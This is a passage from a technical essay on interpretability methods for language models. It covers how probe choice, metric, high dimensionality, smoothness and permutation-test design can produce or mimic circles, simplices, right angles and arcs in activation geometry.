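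They tested depth and distance in four kinds of structure: grammatical trees, WordNet's hierarchy of word meanings, word order, and random trees. The random trees measure memorisation, since nothing in the activations corresponds to them. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and true values at the best layer, on held-out sentences for the real structures and on the training sentences for the random trees.

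| Task | Standard probe | Rotation and scaling | Same, all eight tasks trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, depth | .856 | .858 | .852 |
| Grammar, distance | .843 | .842 | .832 |
| Word meaning, depth | .892 | .882 | .873 |
| Word meaning, distance | .816 | .803 | .792 |
| Average of the six real tasks | .896 | .891 | .883 |
| Random trees, depth | .206 | .136 | .107 |
| Random trees, distance | .242 | .220 | .208 |
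| Selectivity | .673 | .713 | .726 |

The new probe did almost as well as the general linear probe on real structures and memorised less. Its correlation was a third lower on random depths, but only a tenth lower on random distances. Selectivity, here the average on the real tasks minus the average on the random ones, rose from .673 to .713. The rotation was essential, since the average on real tasks was only .463 when Limisiewicz and Mareček fitted the scaling factors alone, in the model's original coordinates.

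This probe can still stretch the representation, because it has a separate scaling factor for every dimension, so its results don't show that forbidding stretching reduces memorisation. Limisiewicz and Mareček show that it is mathematically equivalent to the standard probe, so for any B there is a rotation and a set of scaling factors that give identical predictions. They also argue that the orthogonal version has fewer degrees of freedom, but for a single task the two have the same number. The standard probe's predictions depend on B only through BᵀB, a symmetric matrix with 524,800 independent entries. The orthogonal version also has 524,800 degrees of freedom, 523,776 from the rotation and 1,024 from the scaling.

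The gain for a single task must therefore come from how the probe is fitted, not from what it can express. The new parametrisation makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent follows a different path. Most scaling factors also shrank to nearly zero without any penalty on them. The probe for depth in the hierarchy of word meanings kept 19 of 1,024 dimensions active, and the probe for random distances kept 399. Adding a mild penalty on the scaling factors reduced the correlation for random depth from .128 to .037, while the correlation for grammatical depth only fell from .858 to .856. The penalty removed a larger fraction of the memorised depth than the change of parametrisation had.

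Joint training restricts the probe because all eight tasks share one rotation and differ only in their scaling factors. This gives 531,968 degrees of freedom in total, compared with about 4.2 million for eight separate standard probes. Joint training had the highest selectivity of the three columns but lost some accuracy.

The shared rotation also provides a common set of axes for comparing tasks, which separately fitted general probes do not. At layer 16, no dimension was active for both grammar and word meaning, so the two kinds of information sat in perpendicular subspaces. This separation almost disappeared in the top layer.

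### A perfect circle in any order

Even an orthonormal probe, which neither stretches nor tilts, can show a meaningless circle. Points that are all equally far from one another form a regular simplex: three make an equilateral triangle, four make a tetrahedron, and seven need six dimensions. If the centroids of m values form a regular simplex, then for any order of the values, there is a two-dimensional orthonormal probe that places the centroids on a perfect circle in that order.

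The proof takes four steps.

1. After a suitable rotation, the simplex has its corners at distance a along m perpendicular axes. The positions of the corners relative to their mean are then a(eᵢ − 1/m), where eᵢ is the unit vector along axis i and 1/m stands for the vector whose entries all equal 1/m.
2. Choose any order, and give each value an angle θᵢ so that the angles are evenly spaced around the circle in that order. The list of all the cosines and the list of all the sines each have m entries. For m of at least 3, each list adds up to zero, the two lists are perpendicular, and the squared length of each is m/2.
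3. Multiply both lists by √(2/m). They now have unit length, so they form the columns of an orthonormal Q. Because each column adds up to zero, subtracting the mean has no effect on the projection, and corner i lands at a√(2/m)·(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ). That is a circle of radius a√(2/m).
4. The squared distances of the corners from their mean add up to a²(m − 1). In the plane they add up to m·a²·(2/m) = 2a². The plane therefore holds 2/(m − 1) of the variance.

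For seven weekdays, the share is one third, and each of the 360 possible closed routes through the days has such a plane. Points drawn from isotropic noise in many dimensions come very close to forming a regular simplex. If the seven centroids were independent random vectors with 4,096 normally distributed entries each, the distances between them would typically vary by about 1%. Projected onto the right plane, with perpendicular axes on the same scale, they would form an almost regular heptagon with the days in order.

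One third is also the chance level for a circle through seven isotropic centroids in the reverse fit, so the share of variance again separates a real ring from this one. The separation improves with the number of values. The plane holds 18% of a simplex of twelve months and 2% of a simplex of 100 numbers. (Leaving a value out exposes the simplex as well, because its missing corner is equally far from all the others.)

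### Which distances count

We have so far assumed that the distances between raw activations are the right ones, which supporters of general linear probes dispute. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the last step of a language model. The model computes a logit λᵀγ for each word in its vocabulary, where λ is the final activation and γ is the word's unembedding vector. As with a probe and its activations, we can replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, without changing any logit. Training depends on these vectors only through the output probabilities, so the training objective has the same value for every choice of A.

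We can turn the ellipse into a circle without changing the model's predictions by dividing the long coordinate of every final activation by 10 and multiplying the matching coordinate of every unembedding vector by 10. If both versions describe the same model, it is hard to see why one shape should be the true one. The weights of a later layer inside the network can also multiply a direction by 10, so a direction with little variance may still have a large effect on the output.

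Real features also need not be orthogonal to each other. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the feature adds to the activation, from its probe vector, which reads the feature out. Suppose the feature "cat" adds (1, 0) and the feature "happy" adds (0.8, 0.6), which are 37 degrees apart. The probe vector (1, −1.33) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and (0, 1.67) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". These probe vectors recover both features exactly, but they are not orthonormal, since they are 143 degrees apart and each has length 1.67. If the two features vary independently and by the same amount, the best rotation with a single scale factor reaches only R² = 0.80 in this plane.

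Garg and colleagues prove that such arrangements can be far more extreme. They add one long vector to every representation vector and a different long vector to every probe vector, so that the representation vectors are all nearly parallel to one another, as are the probe vectors. Each feature's representation vector is then nearly perpendicular to its probe vector, yet linear readout still works whenever few features are active at once. These arrangements need long vectors, because if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readout is accurate, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide and the vectors of different features must be nearly perpendicular. Long probe vectors also magnify noise in the activations; in the example, a probe vector of length 1.67 magnifies isotropic noise by the same factor.

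These are good reasons to use a general linear probe to test whether a feature is present, but they don't justify using one to test whether a concept lies on a circle. All points on a circle are equally far from its centre, so whether points form a circle depends on the metric, the rule for measuring distance. In the linear case, the metric is a symmetric matrix M, and the squared distance between x and y is (x − y)ᵀM(x − y). Raw activations with M = I give the ordinary Euclidean distance. A general linear probe W uses M = WWᵀ, so fitting W to a circle amounts to choosing the metric after seeing the targets. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) restricts its comparisons of networks to orthogonal maps for a similar reason, since a general map can absorb differences in scale and reshape the covariance.

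There is also some evidence that the Euclidean metric is not arbitrary in practice. A transformer such as Llama divides each activation by its root-mean-square length before every main processing step. Rotating the activations preserves this length, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. The freedom Park and colleagues describe for the final step therefore does not extend to the layers where most weekday circles and number helices were found. They say they do not address intermediate layers.

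Training may also single out a metric. If it favoured no stretched version of a representation over another, we would expect two networks trained from different random starts to differ by arbitrary stretches. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a 2021 study found that a rotation aligned the later layers of convolutional image networks as accurately as a general linear map did. One possible reason is that gradient descent favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that this bias, combined with next-word prediction, promotes linear representations of concepts. None of this shows that a network relies on Euclidean distances, but it does make them a more reasonable default than a metric fitted to the desired shape.

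### Whitening and the causal inner product

A researcher who distrusts the raw metric can choose another one without looking at the shape. The most common choice is whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. This corresponds to M = C⁻¹, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. Whitened distances stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, so the objection about stretched versions of the same model no longer applies.

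The price is that faint directions, including those that hold only noise, count as much as strong ones. The 10-to-1 ellipse becomes a circle, and an orthonormal probe fitted after whitening scores 1 instead of 0.60. Both results are correct, each for its own metric. *StateBridge* (2026), which translates the internal states of one language model so that another can use them, makes this dependence explicit. It whitens the states, aligns them by rotation, and proves that the rotation preserves every distance in the whitened space, whereas ridge regression distorts them. The proof does not extend to distances between the original states. (Whitening also creates a shape of its own, since seven centroids whitened by their own covariance always form a regular simplex.)

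Park and colleagues derive a metric from the meaning of words instead. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that the values of separable concepts are independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Under that assumption they arrive at the inner product γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′, which in effect whitens the unembedding vectors. Here Cov(γ) is the covariance of those vectors across the vocabulary.

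For activations, the matching squared distance is (λ₁ − λ₂)ᵀCov(γ)(λ₁ − λ₂). Going from λ₁ to λ₂ changes each word's logit, and the squared distance is the variance of those changes across the vocabulary. Two activations are therefore far apart only if they lead to different predictions, and a direction that changes no word's logit relative to the others has zero length.

Requiring perpendicular directions leaves d numbers in the metric free, one for each dimension. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and state that they have no principle for doing so. They tested the result on 27 concepts, such as singular to plural and English to French. In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, most separable pairs were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Surprisingly, most were also nearly perpendicular under the Euclidean inner product, with exceptions such as the direction from frequent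 to infrequent words. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the causal inner product still reflected the meanings of the concepts, but the Euclidean one did not. The Euclidean inner product may therefore not suit one model even if it worked in another.

The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that the method is also limited to concepts that pairs of single tokens can express, and that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness that way. Weekdays would meet that condition wherever each day is a single token. But a ring of weekdays in an early or middle layer goes through many more processing steps before the model applies the unembedding vectors, so a metric built from those vectors may be wrong there.

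### Reading the scores together

Some studies use both kinds of map in sequence. In their work on arithmetic, Kumar and colleagues first find an orthonormal basis for the directions along which the centroids differ. They keep only directions with more variance than 99% of 1,000 label shuffles produce, and they check whether the projection preserves the ranking of distances between individual problems. They then place each candidate shape inside that subspace with a general linear map, which can flatten it. The ribbons and tori they report are therefore identified only up to stretching, and a flattened circle still counts as a circle. This is a sensible way to decide which periodic features a representation contains, but it does not establish that the values are equally spaced.

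The table compares scores for three fits to the same seven centroids: a general linear probe, the reverse fit that predicts the centroids from cos θ and sin θ with a free matrix, and a fit that places the same circle with an orthonormal matrix.

| Arrangement of the seven centroids | General probe | Reverse fit, free matrix | Reverse fit, orthonormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
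| Ellipse, 10 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Regular simplex | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Points from the opening table | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Circle in a plane with 5% of the variance | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A drop from the general probe to the free reverse fit means the centroids also vary in ways the circle does not describe. A further drop to the orthonormal fit means the ring is there but flattened.

The general linear probe tests whether a later linear step could recover each day's place on a circle, while the orthonormal fit tests whether the days are arranged on a circle in the stated metric and how much of the variation among them the circle accounts for. The last row shows why it is useful to report both. A circle with 5% of the variance scores far below the chance level of one third on the orthonormal fit, yet a later layer could amplify that plane and use it. The general probe's score of 1 is not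 evidence for that possibility, because with only seven centroids it is the same for all five arrangements. A researcher who suspects a weak circle needs a concept with many more values, or an intervention on that plane.

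## Shapes that high dimension and smoothness produce on their own

Random points in thousands of dimensions form an almost regular simplex, even when no probe is fitted. Random directions in these spaces are also nearly perpendicular, and one well-known claim about language models depends on whether its right angles are meaningful. The arcs and loops in plots of ordered concepts come from smoothness and appear even if the activations follow a random walk.

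### Right angles by default

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If a vector points in a random direction in d dimensions, its squared cosines with the d axes add up to 1. No axis is special, so each squared cosine averages 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. This is 0.71 in a plane but 0.022 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, which corresponds to an angle of 88.7 degrees. In 2,048 dimensions, only about six random pairs in a million have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1.

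This estimate assumes that all directions have the same variance. If the vectors have covariance C, the typical cosine is roughly √tr(C²)/tr(C). Suppose ten of the 2,048 directions share half the variance and the others share the rest. The typical cosine is then 0.16, about seven times the equal-variance value of 0.022. Whitening brings it back to 0.022, so it pushes most pairs of vectors towards a right angle whatever they represent.

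Random categories also look well separated. Suppose an invented category contains 100 random words, and each word's vector has 2,048 independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1. A word's squared length is then about 2,048, while the squared length of the category's mean is only about 20.5, because the independent entries largely cancel. If we project every word onto the category's mean, scaled so that the mean is at 1, the category's own words average exactly 1, all other words average 0, and the spread around each value is about 0.22. The two groups are 4.5 standard deviations apart only because each of the category's words contributes 1% of the mean.

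Three such categories have means that are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. A plot of the plane through them shows an equilateral triangle with 100 words clustered around each corner. A new word assigned to one of the categories would land near 0 instead, because it was not used to compute the mean.

Finding a simplex is even weaker evidence of structure, because any k points in general position form one if the space has at least k − 1 dimensions. If the space has more than k − 1 dimensions, another random point will almost never lie inside the simplex, because the simplex itself has only k − 1.

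### Hierarchies as right angles, categories as polytopes

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended work on the causal inner product to concepts such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. They argue that a hierarchy of concepts should appear as right angles and a set of categories as a polytope, which is a polygon generalized to higher dimensions.

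The argument concerns the last step of a language model, where each word's logit is the inner product of the final activation and the word's whitened unembedding vector g. A vector ℓ represents "animal" if adding it to the activation makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else, including the relative probabilities of different animals. Adding ℓ raises a word's logit by ℓᵀg, so this value must be the same for all animal words. If it were larger for "dog" than for "cat", adding ℓ would also favour dogs over cats. All other words must share a value of ℓᵀg too, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value zero. Park and colleagues then set the length of ℓ so that the projection of every animal word's vector onto ℓ is ℓ itself.

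The right angles follow from the same requirement. The animal vector must not change the balance between mammals and birds, and the bird vector minus the mammal vector is the direction that changes it. Under the causal inner product, these two directions are perpendicular. By a similar argument, the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it.

Suppose the model can set the probabilities of mammal, bird and fish freely. If the three category vectors lay on one line, moving along it to favour fish would also change the balance between mammals and birds. The vectors must therefore form a triangle, and k categories must form a simplex with k corners.

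The researchers tested these predictions on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in that vocabulary. For each category, they computed the mean of its whitened word vectors and tilted it away from directions in which the category's own words differ. This is a variant of linear discriminant analysis. The resulting direction is Cov(g)†E(g), where E(g) is the mean, Cov(g) is the covariance within the category and † denotes a generalised inverse. The sample covariance is unreliable with so few words per category, so they used an estimator that pulls it towards a multiple of the identity matrix.

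The resulting plots match the theory closely. Words for mammals, birds and fish gather around the corners of a triangle, and the animal vector is perpendicular to it. However, Park and colleagues plotted the same words they had used to estimate the corners, and random categories also look well separated when plotted this way.

### Nonsense categories and the whitening step

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged both claims by running the original code on other word lists. In a list of emotions, words for joy were spread around zero along the sadness direction, although joy and sadness are opposites. Five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated objects each showed the same right angles and formed the same simplices. A random, untrained unembedding matrix also produced both.

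They blame the whitening step and consider two cases. In the first, the space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular, apart from a small correction for the mean, so the predicted relations hold for any hierarchy, even a made-up one.

Their example has six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. The first three are "bleggs", the last three are "rubes", and a alone is a "lant". After whitening, the tokens are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The blegg vector is the mean of a, b and c, and the step from it to the lant vector is a minus that mean. The product of the two is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so they are perpendicular, although the categories mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues add the three vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2. The averaging is needed to put each blegg on the tip of the blegg vector,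 and it makes their example work.)

The second case is real models, which have more tokens than dimensions. Gemma's 256,000 token vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions. Golechha and colleagues argue that most will still be nearly perpendicular, and that invented hierarchies should satisfy the relations with errors of about 1/√d, or 0.022 for Gemma. A cosine would have to be clearly smaller than 0.022 to be evidence for the theory.

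The second case is weaker than the first. If all whitened vectors have the same length, their root-mean-square cosine over all pairs is exactly 1/√d, whatever the words mean. But this fixes only an average over some 65 billion ordered pairs. A category of 100 words has only 10,000 of those pairs, and even if all its vectors coincided, the mean squared cosine would rise by less than 0.1%. Whitening therefore explains why unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular, but related words can still point in similar directions.

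### What the published controls show

Park replied on LessWrong and agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines. He also objected to the emotion plot because it showed words for joy in the plane of the sadness and emotion vectors, although no joy vector had been estimated. When he estimated one from the same word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, ten times the typical chance value. The two vectors thus share a component, as they should if joy and sadness are branches of one hierarchy. The researchers also argued that the joy and sadness vectors need not have a negative cosine, since some contexts make both words more likely.

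The published version compares Gemma with a baseline in which the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words. Shuffling destroys the meaning of every category but keeps its size and its overlap with other categories.

| Test | Gemma's vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection of the words used in the fit | 1 | 1 |
| Average projection of held-out words | near 1 | near 0 |
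| Cosine between sibling categories, such as mammal and bird | clearly positive | near 0 |
| Cosine between the parent vector and the step from parent to child | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same, with separate samples of words for parent and child | near 0 | about −0.2 |

The scaling of the concept vectors forces the 1 in the first row. The second row is good evidence that Gemma's categories share a real component. Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70% of the category's words and projected the other 30% onto it. These projections matched the theory, while in the shuffled version they were near 0, as expected for new members of a random category. Random vectors don't produce the similarity between siblings in the third row either. The results were much the same for the verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B.

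The right angles are much weaker evidence, because shuffled words also produce them. Park and colleagues trace this to set inclusion: every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal. Suppose a child category holds 100 of its parent's 400 words, and each word's vector has d independent random coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of the parent's mean is about d/400. The dot product of the two means is also about d/400, because each of the 100 shared words adds about d/(100 × 400). The step from parent to child is the child's mean minus the parent's, so its dot product with the parent's mean is close to zero, and the two are nearly perpendicular even in random data.

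To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that a child's sample was no longer part of its parent's. The shuffled vectors were then no longer at right angles, and the size of the deviation does not depend on the dimension. For a child with a quarter to a half of its parent's words, the expected cosine is between −0.16 and −0.24. The cosines for Gemma's vectors stayed near 0, and the researchers conclude that the right angles reflect meaning.

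The control shows that Gemma's categories are coherent, which the held-out words had already shown, but it does not show that a true hierarchy has its own geometry. Suppose a parent consists of two equally large groups whose means, a and b, are perpendicular and equally long. The parent's mean is (a + b)/2, and the step from there to the first group is (a − b)/2. Their dot product is (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/4 = 0, whether or not the two groups are related. If concept vectors were plain means, an invented parent that merged mammals with furniture could therefore pass the test, and it would still pass with separate samples as long as each group's mean was stable. The fitted vectors are not exactly means, but Park and colleagues describe them as similar.

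Another baseline replaced each parent with a random category, and the cosines moved far from zero. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain the near-zero cosines for the real parents. But if a random vector p is perpendicular to the child vector and equally long, the child vector minus p has a cosine of −0.71 with p. Near-perpendicular vectors are therefore enough to produce the large cosines in this baseline.

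Park and colleagues also tested whether a concept vector changes only its own concept. Adding the normalised direction from plant to animal raised animal words over plant words by 5.1 logits on average and changed the balance between mammals and reptiles by only 0.06. These shifts are products of the added vector and the unembedding vectors, so they are the same in every context. The paper gives no shuffled baseline for them. Two random categories of 100 words each would show a shift of about 6.4 between them and 0 between their subcategories. Random categories of 50 words, the smallest size allowed, would reach about 9. One of the other two examples, from scientist to contestant, reached 14.4, which is too large for chance to explain.

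Finally, the right angles appear only after whitening. When the researchers only centred the unembedding vectors, the cosines were no longer close to zero. The claim therefore depends on accepting the causal inner product as the right metric for these vectors. Like the earlier work on the causal inner product, it covers only the model's final step and single-token concepts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tries to overcome these limits by studying intermediate layers.

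### Arcs and loops from a random walk

The polytope dispute concerns categories without an order. For years, ages or counts, chance produces different shapes, because neighbouring values usually have similar activations.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to the simplest smooth data, a random walk. A random walk starts at a point and adds an independent random step each time. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two points of the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. Points 100 steps apart are only ten times as far apart as neighbours, so the path keeps turning into new dimensions and never follows a line or a circle.

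PCA nevertheless finds smooth waves in such a walk. Over n steps, the position along the k-th component follows cos(πkt/n), where t is the number of steps taken so far. The components' shares of the variance are

ρₖ = 6/(π²k²),

which gives 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Slow waves dominate because a random walk travels far over long stretches and only a little over short ones.

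With θ = πt/n, a plot of the first two components shows cos 2θ against cos θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the points lie on a parabola, which looks like a clean arc. The second and third components give a curve that crosses itself once, forming a loop. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match to these curves. The result holds for any distribution of steps, provided they average zero, have finite variance and spread over many more directions than there are steps.

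They were interested in plots of a network's weights during training, which often show such arcs. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. They also studied random walks with a pull towards a central point. The components were still waves, but a stronger pull spread the variance more evenly among them. When the pull was strong enough to make the points independent, no component stood out.

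Statisticians have long known the arc as the horseshoe effect. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses it in the 2005 votes of the United States House of Representatives. Multidimensional scaling maps points using their pairwise distances, and its map of the House was a horseshoe. The paper shows that this happens when the data have a hidden order but only short distances are informative. If all pairs beyond some gap look about equally far apart, a straight line cannot reproduce the distances, so the map bends.

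Neuroscientists call the waves phantom oscillations, after a 2023 paper by Shinn, because they can appear in data that contain no oscillation. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that dimensionality reduction optimises for particular statistical features, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

### Fitting circles and helices to smooth data

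Smoothness also raises the scores of the reverse fit. The table compares the expected share of variance for 100 independent random vectors with that for a random walk through 100 values.

| Features | Independent vectors | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1% | 60% |
| Circle with one full turn | 2% | 61% |
| Line and one full turn (a helix) | 3% | 82% |
| Circle with ten turns | 2% | 0.6% |

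Requiring the matrix that places the circle in activation space to be orthonormal hardly helps distinguish a real circle from a random walk, because a circle with one full turn still accounts for 57% of the walk's variance. Shuffling the labels does not help either, because it destroys the smoothness along with the supposed circle, so even a random walk fits a circle much better than its shuffled versions do. New prompts about the same values would not help, since they would show the same arc.

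Distances in the full space are better than a low-dimensional projection for telling a circle from a random walk. The first and last values are neighbours on a circle with one full turn, but in a random walk they are typically farther apart than any other pair. A researcher who sees a ring of years should check whether the first year lies next to the last in the full space.

The table separates the slow features of Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix from the fast ones. Any smooth sequence of 100 numbers would show a line and a wave with a period of 100, so their share of the variance is weak evidence for a helix. Smoothness makes fast waves weaker than they would be in independent noise, so if waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 hold much of the variance, the network must represent something like the last digit.

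The number of dimensions a curve needs is also ambiguous evidence of structure. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance, but the first six principal components of a random walk capture 91%. Showing that the model uses the curve requires other evidence.

### Real shapes with a simple cause

An arc in a PCA plot of years correctly shows that the years are in order and that neighbouring years have similar activations. But PCA adds the impression that they lie on a simple curve in a plane. Other shapes are fully present in the activations but have a much simpler cause than a computation by the network.

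The clearest case is a closed random walk, which ends where it starts. The table shows the expected shares for twelve values, such as the months.

| Twelve values | First component | Second component | Plot of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random vectors | 9% | 9% | No order |
| Random walk | 62% | 16% | An arc |
| Closed random walk | 31% | 31% | A circle in calendar order |

December lies next to January in the full space, so the circle in the last row is not an artefact of the plot. Nobody designed it; a cyclic order and a similarity that fades with distance around the cycle are enough to produce it.

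Karkada and colleagues show that in ordinary text, how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so January and March occur together as often as June and August. They call this translation symmetry and prove that it determines the geometry of word embeddings.

This symmetry leads to a circle. Simple embedding methods such as word2vec in effect arrange words along the leading eigenvectors of a matrix M of co-occurrence scores. Suppose each month is given the value cos θ, where θ is its angle in the yearly cycle, and this list is multiplied by M. For a month at angle θ, the two months g steps away on either side together contribute f(g)·[cos(θ + gφ) + cos(θ − gφ)] = 2f(g)·cos(gφ)·cos θ, where φ = 30 degrees and f(g) is the co-occurrence score of months g steps apart. Every interval contributes cos θ times a factor that doesn't depend on θ, so the cosine wave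 is an eigenvector of M. The sine wave is another, with the same eigenvalue. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, the embedding is equally wide in both directions and the months lie on a circle.

Historical years have the same symmetry but don't return to the start, and they form a smooth open curve. Co-occurrence of city names reflects the cities' locations, which is why a linear probe can recover latitude and longitude. Karkada and colleagues report that the predicted shapes match those in large text embedding models and language models.

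*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the same reasoning to hierarchies. Co-occurrence is assumed to depend only on the number of steps between two words in WordNet and to fall with each step. In a seven-word example, "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" branches into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" branches into "bird" and "fish". The fitted co-occurrence score drops to 29% of its previous value with each step. The first component of the resulting matrix has the same sign for all seven words and accounts for 25% of the total. The second, with 20%, separates plants from animals. The next two, with 13% each, separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

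Nava and Wyart proved that this order, from coarse divisions to fine ones, holds for any regular binary tree if the scores are positive and fall with distance. They also sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet. The leading components of both word2vec and Gemma's unembedding vectors matched the prediction much better for these trees than for shuffled words.

Nava and Wyart also repeated the test of Park and colleagues on vectors built from the fitted scores alone. The step from parent to child was again nearly perpendicular to the parent, while shuffled parents gave clearly different angles. Even without noise, the angle was not exactly 90 degrees, although the theory of Park and colleagues requires it to be. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to the model but does not arise because of its function. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that co-occurrence is enough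 to produce the pattern. The proof covers word2vec, and they leave open how transformers acquire the same geometry during training.

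## Permutation tests and matched null models

A score means little until we say which null model we are comparing it with. For example, a circle can fit the data far better than it fits independent noise, but no better than it fits a random walk. A permutation test makes the comparison without needing a formula for the null distribution. It repeatedly breaks one relationship in the real data by shuffling, leaves the rest unchanged, and counts how often the shuffled data score at least as well as the original. The test can only detect structure that the shuffle destroys, so its usefulness depends on what is shuffled.

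### The procedure

1. Compute the score on the real data, for example the share of variance that a circle accounts for when an orthonormal matrix places it in activation space.
2. Shuffle the link that the hypothesis asserts. For days on a circle in calendar order, this means reassigning the seven day names to the seven centroids.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including every choice that depended on the data, such as the layer, the plane or the period.
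4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, and compute p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one)/(K + 1).

If the names mean nothing, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores, so p is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Without the 1 in the numerator, p would be 0 whenever no shuffle matched the real score, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

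If a permutation test doesn't repeat the researcher's whole search on every shuffle, noise can look like a discovery. Suppose a researcher looks for a circle of the seven days of the week by plotting every pair of the first ten principal components at each of 28 layers, for a total of 1,260 planes. Even if the days' centroids are pure noise, each plane has a 1 in 360 chance of showing them in calendar order around the centre, in either direction, so we would expect 3.5 such planes. A researcher who picks one of them and shuffles the names only in that plane will get a p-value close to 1/360. If every shuffle searches all 1,260 planes, the shuffled names appear in calendar order just as often as the real ones, and the result is no longer significant.

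For seven days, we can score all 360 distinct orders instead of sampling, since starting the week on a different day or running it backwards does not change the fit. The calendar order is one of them, so p cannot fall below 1/360, or about 0.0028. Drawing more random shuffles does not lower this minimum, because about 28 out of 9,999 shuffles will reproduce the calendar order, and p will again be about 0.003.

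A regular ring gives the lowest possible p-value, because the calendar order scores 1 and the best wrong order, with two neighbouring days swapped, scores 0.80. If the centroids form a regular simplex, all 360 orders tie at 0.33 and p = 1. An ellipse twice as long as it is wide gives the same p-value as the regular ring, because the calendar order again scores highest. The p-value therefore measures only the evidence for the order, and researchers need to report the score as well.

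The test is not useful with only a few values, because the number of distinct orders limits how small p can be. Five values have 12 distinct orders, so p cannot go below 0.083, and four seasons have only three, so p cannot go below 0.33. Adding prompts does not lower these limits because it does not change the number of orders. Twelve months have about 20 million orders, so the limit is negligible.

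### Correcting for a search

If a researcher tests for a weekday circle at each of 32 layers, the simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 0.05 threshold by 32. The new threshold of 0.0016 is below 1/360, the smallest p-value the test can produce, so no layer could pass.

A better method applies each of the 360 orders to all 32 layers and keeps that order's highest score from any layer. If the calendar order has the highest of these 360 maxima, p = 1/360 for the claim that at least one layer has the days in order. Because every layer receives the same shuffle, the maxima account for how similar the layers are. This method, called the maxT procedure, limits the chance of even one false positive.

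That standard is too strict for a screening study that tests hundreds of separate claims and can tolerate a few mistakes. Such studies usually control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among those they accept. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × i/m, where i is its position in the list, and accepts it along with all smaller ones. With 32 layers, two p-values of 1/360 are enough, because the threshold for the second position is 0.05 × 2/32 = 0.0031. (The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence.)

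Both corrections need a complete list of what the researcher tried. A layer that someone inspected and dropped still belongs in the count.

### When shuffling is legitimate

The p-value is valid only if the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that every shuffled version would be as probable as the original if the link under test did not exist. This condition often fails when prompts are related.

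Suppose a researcher compares two networks on 200 prompts, which consist of 20 sentences in ten paraphrases each. On average, 91% of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other. If we shuffle the prompts individually, the expected overlap is only 10/199, or about 5%. But if nine of each prompt's ten neighbours in both networks are the other paraphrases of the same sentence, then shuffling whole sentences, with their paraphrases kept together, gives an expected overlap of just over 90%. In that case, the 91% overlap shows that both networks put paraphrases close together, but is little evidence that they arrange the 20 sentences alike.

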